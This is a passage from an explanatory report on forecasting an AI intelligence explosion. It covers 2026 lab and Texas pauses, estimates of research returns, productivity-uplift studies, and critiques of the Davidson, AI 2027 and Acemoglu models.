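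These pauses are short compared with forecasts measured in years. If software efficiency doubles every nine months, six weeks of complete standstill leaves it about 10% lower than it would have been. A single pause delays growth without changing the exponent λ − β.

Anthropic's other new rule could matter more if progress accelerates. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help create its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The wait adds directly to the time between model generations, so it would lengthen a three-month cycle by only 15% but triple a one-week cycle. Amodei recommends 60–90 days, which would add at least two-thirds to a three-month cycle. UNN attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors' demands.

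The laboratories' actions support both sides of the argument about regulation, because accidents did provoke restraint but rivalry helped to keep it brief. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Yicai, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026). Amodei wants federal law to require safety measures, because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to bind every company. In August there was still no formal agreement to slow down (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026), although the White House planned to vet frontier models before their wide release. In September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

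Texas slowed construction for different reasons. Residents objected to data centres' use of water and electricity, and developers had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts of demand (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times what the state's main grid supplied at its 2023 peak, so developers would probably never have built most of the projects. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for new grid connections until regulators completed an audit. The halt did not cover projects below 75 megawatts, projects with their own power plants, or parts of Texas outside the main grid (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*). In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits.

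The environmental pause lasted less than three months. Regulators resumed reviewing permits in November, before the audit's findings were public, and soon approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until legislators passed stricter laws. A week before the audit was due on 10 December, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their individual figures, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

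The Texas pause affects forecasts that depend on rapid hardware growth. It would barely slow a software intelligence explosion on existing chips, and companies can build in other states. But opposition grew along with construction, much as people become more cautious when deaths rise in an epidemic. If more states respond the same way, data-centre construction will face the most resistance in the scenarios where it is forecast to grow fastest.

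### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some modellers, including the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answer that their forecasts are explicitly conditional and estimate how fast AI could advance if developers went as fast as technically feasible. Leaving politics out is then a stated limit of scope, provided nobody quotes the resulting date as a prediction of what will happen.

The condition is easy to misread. Suppose AI progress at full speed would be explosive in half of possible futures and gradual in the other half. Suppose also people slow AI down in 80% of the explosive cases and 20% of the gradual ones.

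| Question | Chance of explosive progress |
|---|---|
| What if everyone went at full speed? | 50% |
| What if nobody turns out to slow AI down? | 20% |
| What will happen? | 10% |

The second figure is lower than the first because an absence of slowdowns is a sign that progress gave people little reason to react. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs the first figure to know what the restrictions would prevent. It can also use a full-speed forecast to work out how much warning it would have, or how long a waiting period between models should be. A school system planning for 2035 needs the third figure, which requires an estimate of how people will respond.

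Conditional forecasts are also harder to test. The pauses of 2026 already violated the assumption that development continues at full speed, but a forecaster can adjust for a few lost weeks. If governments stopped frontier training for five years, nobody could observe how far AI would have advanced without the stop. A forecast of an explosion might have persuaded them to act, so the absence of an explosion wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

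## Estimating the returns to AI research

Forecasting how fast AI could advance requires a value for r, the returns to research. Modellers estimate it from the past work of human researchers and assume that AI systems doing research would face similar returns. Most of their estimates for software are so close to 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown, that modest errors in the data can switch the forecast from one to the other.

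### From growth rates to returns

The simplest method compares two growth rates. Suppose technology A and research effort L have each grown at a steady pace for decades. In the ideas equation, A can grow steadily only if the contribution of extra researchers exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas:

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

Since r is λ/β, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors used this method in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), assuming λ is 1. They estimated β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the American economy, which makes r 5 for chips and about 1/3 for the economy.

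Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a case where r is 0.7 and λ is 1. With a fixed supply of chips, automated researchers would then take 35% longer for each doubling of software efficiency than for the one before. Progress would slow but could still be dramatic for a while. If the first doubling took a month, the fifth would be complete about ten months after the start, and software would be about 30 times as efficient.

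Data from periods of steady growth can be used to estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β. An r of 1.2 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.83, or that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last in the first case and 7% less in the second. The method can therefore indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. Estimating λ and β separately requires data from periods when research effort sped up or slowed down, and such data are scarce.

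### What to count as research

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare the ratio of growth rates, which they consider a rough method, with regression and two methods that allow for random shocks. They conclude that better statistics can't fully solve the underlying problem of knowing what to count as research and as progress.

Bloom and his co-authors had trouble matching research to its results. They considered including the falling price of light, but couldn't work out which researchers to count, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper. They published only the cases where they trusted the match.

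Estimates for software also depend on whose work is counted. Stockfish, a free chess program, became much more efficient in 2020 when its developers adopted neural networks, a technique advanced mostly by people outside computer chess. Counting only Stockfish's developers misses that work, while counting everyone who writes game-playing programs includes many people who contributed nothing to Stockfish. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster than the broad one, so using it gives a lower estimate of the returns, r.

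Counting researchers also ignores differences in their productivity. If a field grows quickly and its newest researchers are less productive than the average, research effort grows more slowly than the headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort improved a model's fit significantly over a version with λ = 0, in which research effort has no effect. Since nobody believes that research effort has no effect, the result probably means that the data are too few and too noisy to reveal it.

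For AI, the most serious omission from headcounts is computing power. Laboratories bought far more chips for experiments while they were hiring, so some of the progress credited to new staff was due to the chips. In Tadepalli's figures, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. With growth this fast, r is the ratio of the logarithms of the two factors, or 1.07. If experimental compute counts as two-thirds of research input, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.80.

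### Estimates by field

The estimates in the first two rows of the table come from Bloom and his co-authors. Researchers at Epoch AI produced the other estimates, which Eth and Davidson and Tadepalli collect.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.3 | Not given here |
| Computer chips | 5 | Not given here |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given here |
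| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 | Not given here |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic puzzles) | 3.5 | Not given here |

Eth and Davidson take these figures as evidence that r for AI software is probably above 1. Their case is reasonable but weaker than the number of rows suggests, because the software estimates are not independent. They come from one research group and mostly use the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Forethought acknowledges that its two main reports on a software intelligence explosion draw heavily on the same set of estimates.

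The vision figure also measures how efficiently developers could train a system, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a laboratory can run one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this mismatch, but point out that developers can use gains in training efficiency to build a more capable system instead of one that needs less compute, and that efficiency figures leave out the value of new abilities. Counting these benefits would raise r.

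Fields with good records of past progress may be ones that progressed unusually well. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the algorithm families had hardly improved on very large problems over several decades. In about a quarter of the families, efficiency had doubled more than once a year on average.

Automated research would also go far outside the range of these data. Staff and compute at the laboratories have grown at similar rates in recent years. As with σ, even a perfect estimate of r from this period might not apply if research labour grew while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

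### How fast algorithms improve

The growth rate of A, the other half of the calculation, is just as uncertain. The table lists estimates of how much less computing AI needs each year to achieve a given result. The last column divides each estimate by the same growth in research staff, 2.4-fold a year. The growth figures come from Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
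|---|---|---|
| Pretraining gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Pretraining small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All stages of development (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages of development (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.7 |

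The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Estimates that cover every stage of building a model should be higher than those for pretraining alone. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but part of this drop comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and small models that developers trained for longer to make them cheaper to run. The 3.2-fold figure excludes the contribution of hardware, but it covers only open models over about a year and a half, and its 90% range is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

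There is a deeper problem with measuring A as a residual, meaning whatever improvement growth in training compute doesn't explain. Suppose new algorithms work only on large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability as long as A is below T. If T stops growing, capability levels off at T² however good the algorithms become. Historical data from a period of rapid growth in T could look the same as in a model where algorithms and compute always multiply, although the two models make opposite predictions about fixed chips.

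Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that this may be too pessimistic, because developers may have found algorithms that suit large models as a result of building large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make good use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Researchers cannot determine from historical time series how well that search would go.

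Data may be another missing input. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of training text probably gives a one-time gain, but AI could help design new training tasks for a long time. If laboratories paid more each year for better data, headcounts would again understate the growth in research input.

### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

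Cunningham and colleagues use these estimates to ask whether today's AI already contributes enough to research to make progress self-sustaining. They apply their feedback condition to a single loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI contributes to further research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set r at 1 because efficiency, staff and experimental compute all roughly tripled each year. When r is 1, growth in efficiency sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so each point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point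 more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain that growth.

To estimate the current figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no advantage at the start of this period, and for the end they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. This works out to about 9% per point. On this estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by just under 50%, about half of what the loop needs.

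Both numbers could easily be wrong. The 15% threshold depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year with the same growth in research input, the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. If it grows 1.5-fold, the threshold rises to 42%.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overstate their own gains and engineers' time is only one input to research. The survey also comes from the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would be 9%, but the gain over the last four would be 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

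They also suggest estimating the figure from costs. Older data imply that one more index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying this percentage by inference's share of research spending gives the increase in research effort per point. For that increase to reach 15%, inference would have to account for at least half of research spending, even at the upper end of the range. The laboratories have not published that share.

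In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link in the model is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Efficiency and capability together

Tadepalli uses a calibration to examine whether progress would keep accelerating as AI took over more of the research. The calibration starts from an objection to measuring all researchers on one scale. If quantity could always make up for quality, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist.

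Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. Efficiency alone isn't enough, because people's remaining tasks become the bottleneck. Capability alone isn't enough either, since it only spreads the same chips over more tasks. An explosion requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

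efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which human-only work shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, using a weighted average of four estimates. The one based on the cost of running open models gets half the weight, and the other three get a sixth each. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

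No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so the capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. Based on the variation in the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. With σ = 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

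Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. In 95% of the draws, the efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52, while the capability returns ranged more widely, from 0.60 up to 8.22.

| Which returns exceed 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, producing an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges and weights chosen for the inputs, and the central estimate is so close to the threshold that small changes matter. Using only the cost of running models would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36, while counting experimental compute as a research input would lower them to 0.80. The data also cover different periods. The staff growth data start in late 2022, the data on the cost of running models run from April 2024 to November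 2025, and the other efficiency estimates go back to 2012.

The capability returns look more reliable, but only 15 tasks with measured human times were longer than four hours, and none was longer than 18.5 hours. The estimate therefore depends on the same pattern continuing for projects that last weeks or months. Including tasks of one to four hours in the fit would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, they would fall to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

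Leaving out experimental compute makes the model overstate the chance of an explosion, but two other omissions could each make it understate that chance. The model counts better-than-human judgement about what to research only as extra efficiency on one task, and it assumes AI never automates research completely.

The two papers are closer than their headlines suggest, and both results can be true. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1, almost the same as Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07. They find that AI's present contribution is too small to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli finds that it might become large enough if automation continues at its recent pace.

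### Measured and self-reported gains

Measurements of uplift, the increase in speed from using AI, are the most direct evidence of how much today's systems add to research. The best-known is METR's randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

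The trial covered a small group working on mature code with tools that are now obsolete, so its estimate of the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems. Its finding about self-reports remains more relevant. The programmers believed the tools had made them 1.25 times as fast, when their actual speed was 0.84 times what it had been, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's fourfold figure were too high by the same factor, the real gain would be about 2.7-fold, or 6% per index point. However, there is no particular reason to expect a different group to make the same error.

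METR repeated the trial in late 2025 with 57 programmers and reported the results in February 2026. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI for programmers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considers the data unreliable because participants chose which tasks to submit and some did not record their time accurately. If participants held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, the trial would understate the benefit. Recruiting people who are willing to work without AI also gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

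Later self-reports are much higher. Technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code is a poor measure of research, since Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew far less than lines of code.

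Anthropic has also published a measure of its models' judgement. In April 2026, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervise the work, so the 26% share doesn't translate into a gain in speed.

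OpenAI's figures are similarly hard to convert into a research speedup. Its use of research compute for AI coding has grown rapidly, which shows how much its staff value the tools, but not how much faster research went. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

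METR had AI agents work without people on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. Judging by interviews, human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement and kept finding more. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that spending more on agents soon brings diminishing returns. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and a better model might keep finding improvements for longer.

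### Data that laboratories could publish

AI laboratories already have much of the missing information. To estimate the pace of algorithmic progress, Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how much compute they used to train models released since 2024, and to measure efficiency at several scales. Tadepalli would prioritize information on how efficiently frontier models run. In the simulations, knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all other inputs combined. That ranking applies only within a model that leaves out experimental compute.

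Estimating r also requires better data on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues want figures on yearly spending on staff, data, experiments and inference, with staff broken down by seniority and by whether they are researchers or engineers. They also ask for a price index for these inputs, because computing gets cheaper every year while salaries don't. Without an index, nobody can tell how much of a rise in spending reflects more research effort.

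On the link from capability to research, they ask what share of technical advances AI produces and how well AI systems work alone on real training problems. Anthropic has partly addressed these questions by dividing its research into 378 kinds of task and rating how far AI has automated each. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings to replace METR's much narrower set of tasks.

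Cunningham and colleagues also propose a randomised trial to measure the benefit of a more capable model. A laboratory could give some teams its newest system and others an older one, so nobody would have to work without AI. If the models were one index point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a gain of about 9% from one of about 15%. With a five-point gap, the gains would be roughly 1.5-fold and 2.2-fold, so a much smaller trial would be enough to distinguish them.

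## Curve shape, sensitivity and checks against outcomes

Better data would narrow the range of plausible inputs to a takeoff model, but the forecast also depends on the equations that combine those inputs. Two curves can fit the same historical data equally well but give forecast dates decades apart. Critics of the best-known models argue that the choice of curve often affects the forecast more than the data does.

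### Hidden assumptions in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model needs a training requirement for every level of automation, but users set only the requirement for automating all cognitive tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for automating 20% of them. The code calculates the rest by dividing this gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Compared with automating all tasks, the requirement is four steps lower for 50% of tasks, seven steps lower for 20%, and nine and a half steps lower for 5%.

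A critic who examined the code found that raising the compute requirement for full automation while keeping the estimate for 20% fixed has the strange effect of making levels below 20% easier to reach. Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change the estimate for 20%. The user has to raise the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations and widen the gap between 20% and full automation from four orders of magnitude to seven. This also widens the steps between levels below 20%, which lowers their compute requirements.

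| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's best guess | Harder full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Although the new evidence was only about the hardest tasks, automating 5% of tasks now takes about one-twelfth as much compute. The investment "wake-up", which happens when 6% of tasks are automated, therefore comes about two and a half years earlier.

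Davidson responded that if tasks above the 20% level are bunched closely together, those below it probably are too. That is a sensible default, but users can't change it without rewriting the code. The critic rewrote it so that the early requirements were fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. With the harder version of full automation, takeoff then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson had also written that he expected the gap from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the gap from 20% to 100%, but the code made it much smaller. Adjusting the critic's version to match that view brought full automation forward by a little over two years.

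The critic also disputed Davidson's general conclusion from the model that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation if full automation stays equally difficult. In the equations, widening the gap below a fixed requirement for full automation brings the 20% point closer to the present, so AI attracts money and helps with research sooner. But whatever slowed takeoff in reality would probably change other inputs too. If many tasks turned out to be hard to automate, AI might also be a poorer substitute for people in research. The critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowered σ in research from 0.67 to 0.44, and removed the option of using more compute to run a system instead of to train it. The model then gave a slower takeoff and later full automation.

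*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an undated review of Davidson's work, finds a related weakness in his sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their defaults. An input that hardly matters in that test may matter a lot when the other inputs take different values. The reviewer suggests averaging each input's effect over the full range of the others, and testing inputs in pairs.

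The same reviewer questions whether effective compute is simply hardware multiplied by software efficiency. Experiments comparing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with the transformers behind today's language models found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. If that pattern continued, the advantage would grow about 150-fold between 10^24 and 10^36 operations. Simple multiplication would then underestimate progress while training runs are growing. This extra gain wouldn't help a software intelligence explosion, though, because it comes from adding compute.

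### A test of the parallelization penalty

A different reviewer tested how much Davidson's forecast depends on λ, the returns to parallel research. Davidson used 0.7. The reviewer tried 0.1, citing Tamay Besiroglu's estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. This moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

This was a severe change. With λ at 0.7, ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast, but with λ at 0.1, progress is only 1.26 times as fast. The delay is fairly short partly because effective compute also grows through spending on chips, which λ doesn't affect.

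Davidson accepted that his penalty might be too small, but he gave several reasons for keeping λ higher than the estimates suggest. When funding for a field increases quickly, salaries rise, so spending grows faster than the amount of research. His investment figures were already based on how quickly the number of researchers could grow, so using an estimate that included rising salaries would count their effect twice. New human researchers may also be less able than those already in the field, whereas extra copies of an AI system would be just as good as the first.

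A low λ would also make speed more valuable. Suppose a laboratory ran a tenth as many AI researchers, each thinking ten times as fast. With λ at 0.1, progress would be 7.9 times as fast, compared with twice as fast at 0.7. This assumes that experiments could keep up with the faster researchers, which they might not on a fixed stock of chips.

Varying λ alone is also misleading. Past growth data mainly constrain the ratio r, so a modeller who lowers λ should usually lower β too. Lowering both makes any acceleration more gradual but doesn't prevent it.

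### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, using the horizon at 80% success instead of 50%.

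The horizon started at 15 minutes and at first doubled every 4.5 months. In one version of the curve, the doubling time stayed the same. In another, to which the forecasters gave 40–45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second version implies:

time for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months

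The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years whatever its starting value. The table compares the two curves without any speedup from AI's help with research. The targets are two forecasters' estimates, in working time, of the horizon a superhuman coder would need.

| Starting horizon | Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
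|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, starting with AI that is 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. According to titotal, a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

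Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and the fits were almost equally good. By 2030, the horizon reached infinity on one curve but only a few months on the other.

The code that added AI's help with research also conflicted with an estimate by one of the forecasters. When run backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but the forecaster had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30% over roughly that period.

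### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project blamed a bug for that mismatch in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and paid titotal $500. Correcting the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. After other corrections, including some from a second critic, the median under one forecaster's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group also claimed that Davidson's model had an error in some key parameters, and that fixing it would move his median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

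The group responded to the nanosecond test by arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the date, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. By that rule, AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years to complete its first doubling and more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon.

That is a good answer to the test, but the forecast depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and if each took 15% less, after 30 months. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

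The group's main defence of the faster curve is that AI better than people at every task would probably have an infinite horizon, because the horizon measures tasks by how long people take. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such AI, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The group also expects long tasks to depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that carry over from one task to another. But titotal expects long tasks to be harder for AI because there are fewer examples of them to learn from.

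Even if the group is right, the argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated from his programming experience that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. The model uses one percentage throughout because the group found no better curve that was equally simple.

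*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views of how closely a model must match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. The forecasters don't want a few noisy measurements to constrain the curve strongly. With the bug fixed, the faster curve matched the past much better, but they admit this was luck because they hadn't checked the match before publication.

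They replaced the model at the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which measures the difficulty of each doubling by the effective compute it requires. Its central estimate is that each doubling takes 8% less than the one before. It also distinguishes coding labour, compute for experiments, and judgement about which experiments to run. Its forecasts are later overall because the group expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. This outweighs the effect of giving more weight to the faster-than-exponential curve.

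### How the forecasts have done

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events. It estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later revised this to nearer 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75% around November 2027. The scenario also forecast a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best models released in August 2025 scored about 75%.

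These grades show the scenario was too fast, but not wildly so. They provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the early part of the scenario required only rapid, fairly steady progress.

The forecasters have also changed their inputs as new results came in. In December 2025 they put the current doubling time at about 5.5–6 months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* used 4–4.5 months. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, this change alone moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite from about six years away to about four and a half. With a curve like this, a few months of data can move the date by more than a year.

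Expert panels have made the opposite error, underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, to predict AI test results. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. In 2026 the institute said recent results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

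These errors are a reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI's abilities will soon stop improving. They are weaker evidence about economic growth, because someone who underestimated AI's mathematics scores could still be right that hospitals will adopt AI slowly.

### Acemoglu's low forecast

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average reduction in costs:

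productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that about 20% of tasks, by economic value, are exposed to AI, and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. In experiments, AI tools reduced labour costs by about 27%. Labour is slightly more than half of total costs, so total costs on the automated tasks fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

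AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives Acemoglu's estimate as 0.71%, a figure from an earlier draft of his paper, and contrasts it with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by up to 18% a year. Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones, where the right answer depends on context. Diagnosing a cough is a hard task. His estimate falls to 0.53% when he allows for smaller savings on hard tasks.

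The formula is a good approximation for small improvements to a fixed set of tasks, but it can't produce accelerating growth with any inputs. If AI did every task in the economy and eliminated all labour costs, the gain would be about 54%, or 4.4% a year for a decade, and growth would then return to normal. The formula leaves out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up research that leads to better AI. This omission was partly a stated limit of scope, since Acemoglu considered large effects on science unlikely within ten years, but because of it his result isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion.

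He also leaves new tasks out of the main estimate, although he discusses them and warns that some, such as manipulative advertising, could be harmful. Most importantly for a ten-year forecast, the calculation includes little improvement in AI. The 27% saving comes from experiments with writing and customer-support tools from the early 2020s, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision.

His estimate of the cost saving still looks plausible in 2026. The 46% rise in developers' output measured by He and colleagues would reduce labour cost per unit by 32%, and the 30% rise in releases found by Demirer and colleagues would reduce it by 23%. Both figures come from software, though, where AI tools are unusually good. His estimate of the share of tasks is more doubtful, because coding agents now do work that the tools of 2023 could not, and surveys find AI use at work spreading well beyond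 a few occupations, though they don't show how much of each job AI does.

If AI could affect 40% of tasks, firms automated half of those, and labour costs fell by 40%, the gain would be 4.3% over the decade. That is more than six times Acemoglu's estimate, but only about 0.4% a year. Newer data can therefore raise the forecast several times over, but a forecast of explosive growth would require a different equation.

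### Observations that would separate the models

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests starting Davidson's model in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the following decade. This would be a fairly easy test, because Davidson chose some parameters to match that period. The reviewer also wanted him to identify surprising predictions that people could check by around 2027.

AI Frontiers proposes several such checks for economic models. The table combines them with predictions from the other models.

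| Observation | Expected if growth stays modest | Expected if growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | Doubling time stays steady or lengthens | Doubling time keeps shrinking |
| Pay | Falls for easily automated work such as copywriting, but holds up for nurses and skilled trades | Gaps between occupations narrow as AI takes on harder work |
| AI use in health care and other regulated sectors | Levels off | Keeps spreading |
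| Scientific output | Depends mainly on the number of researchers | Rises with spending on compute |
| US growth in income per person by 2030 | About 2% a year | More than 6% a year |

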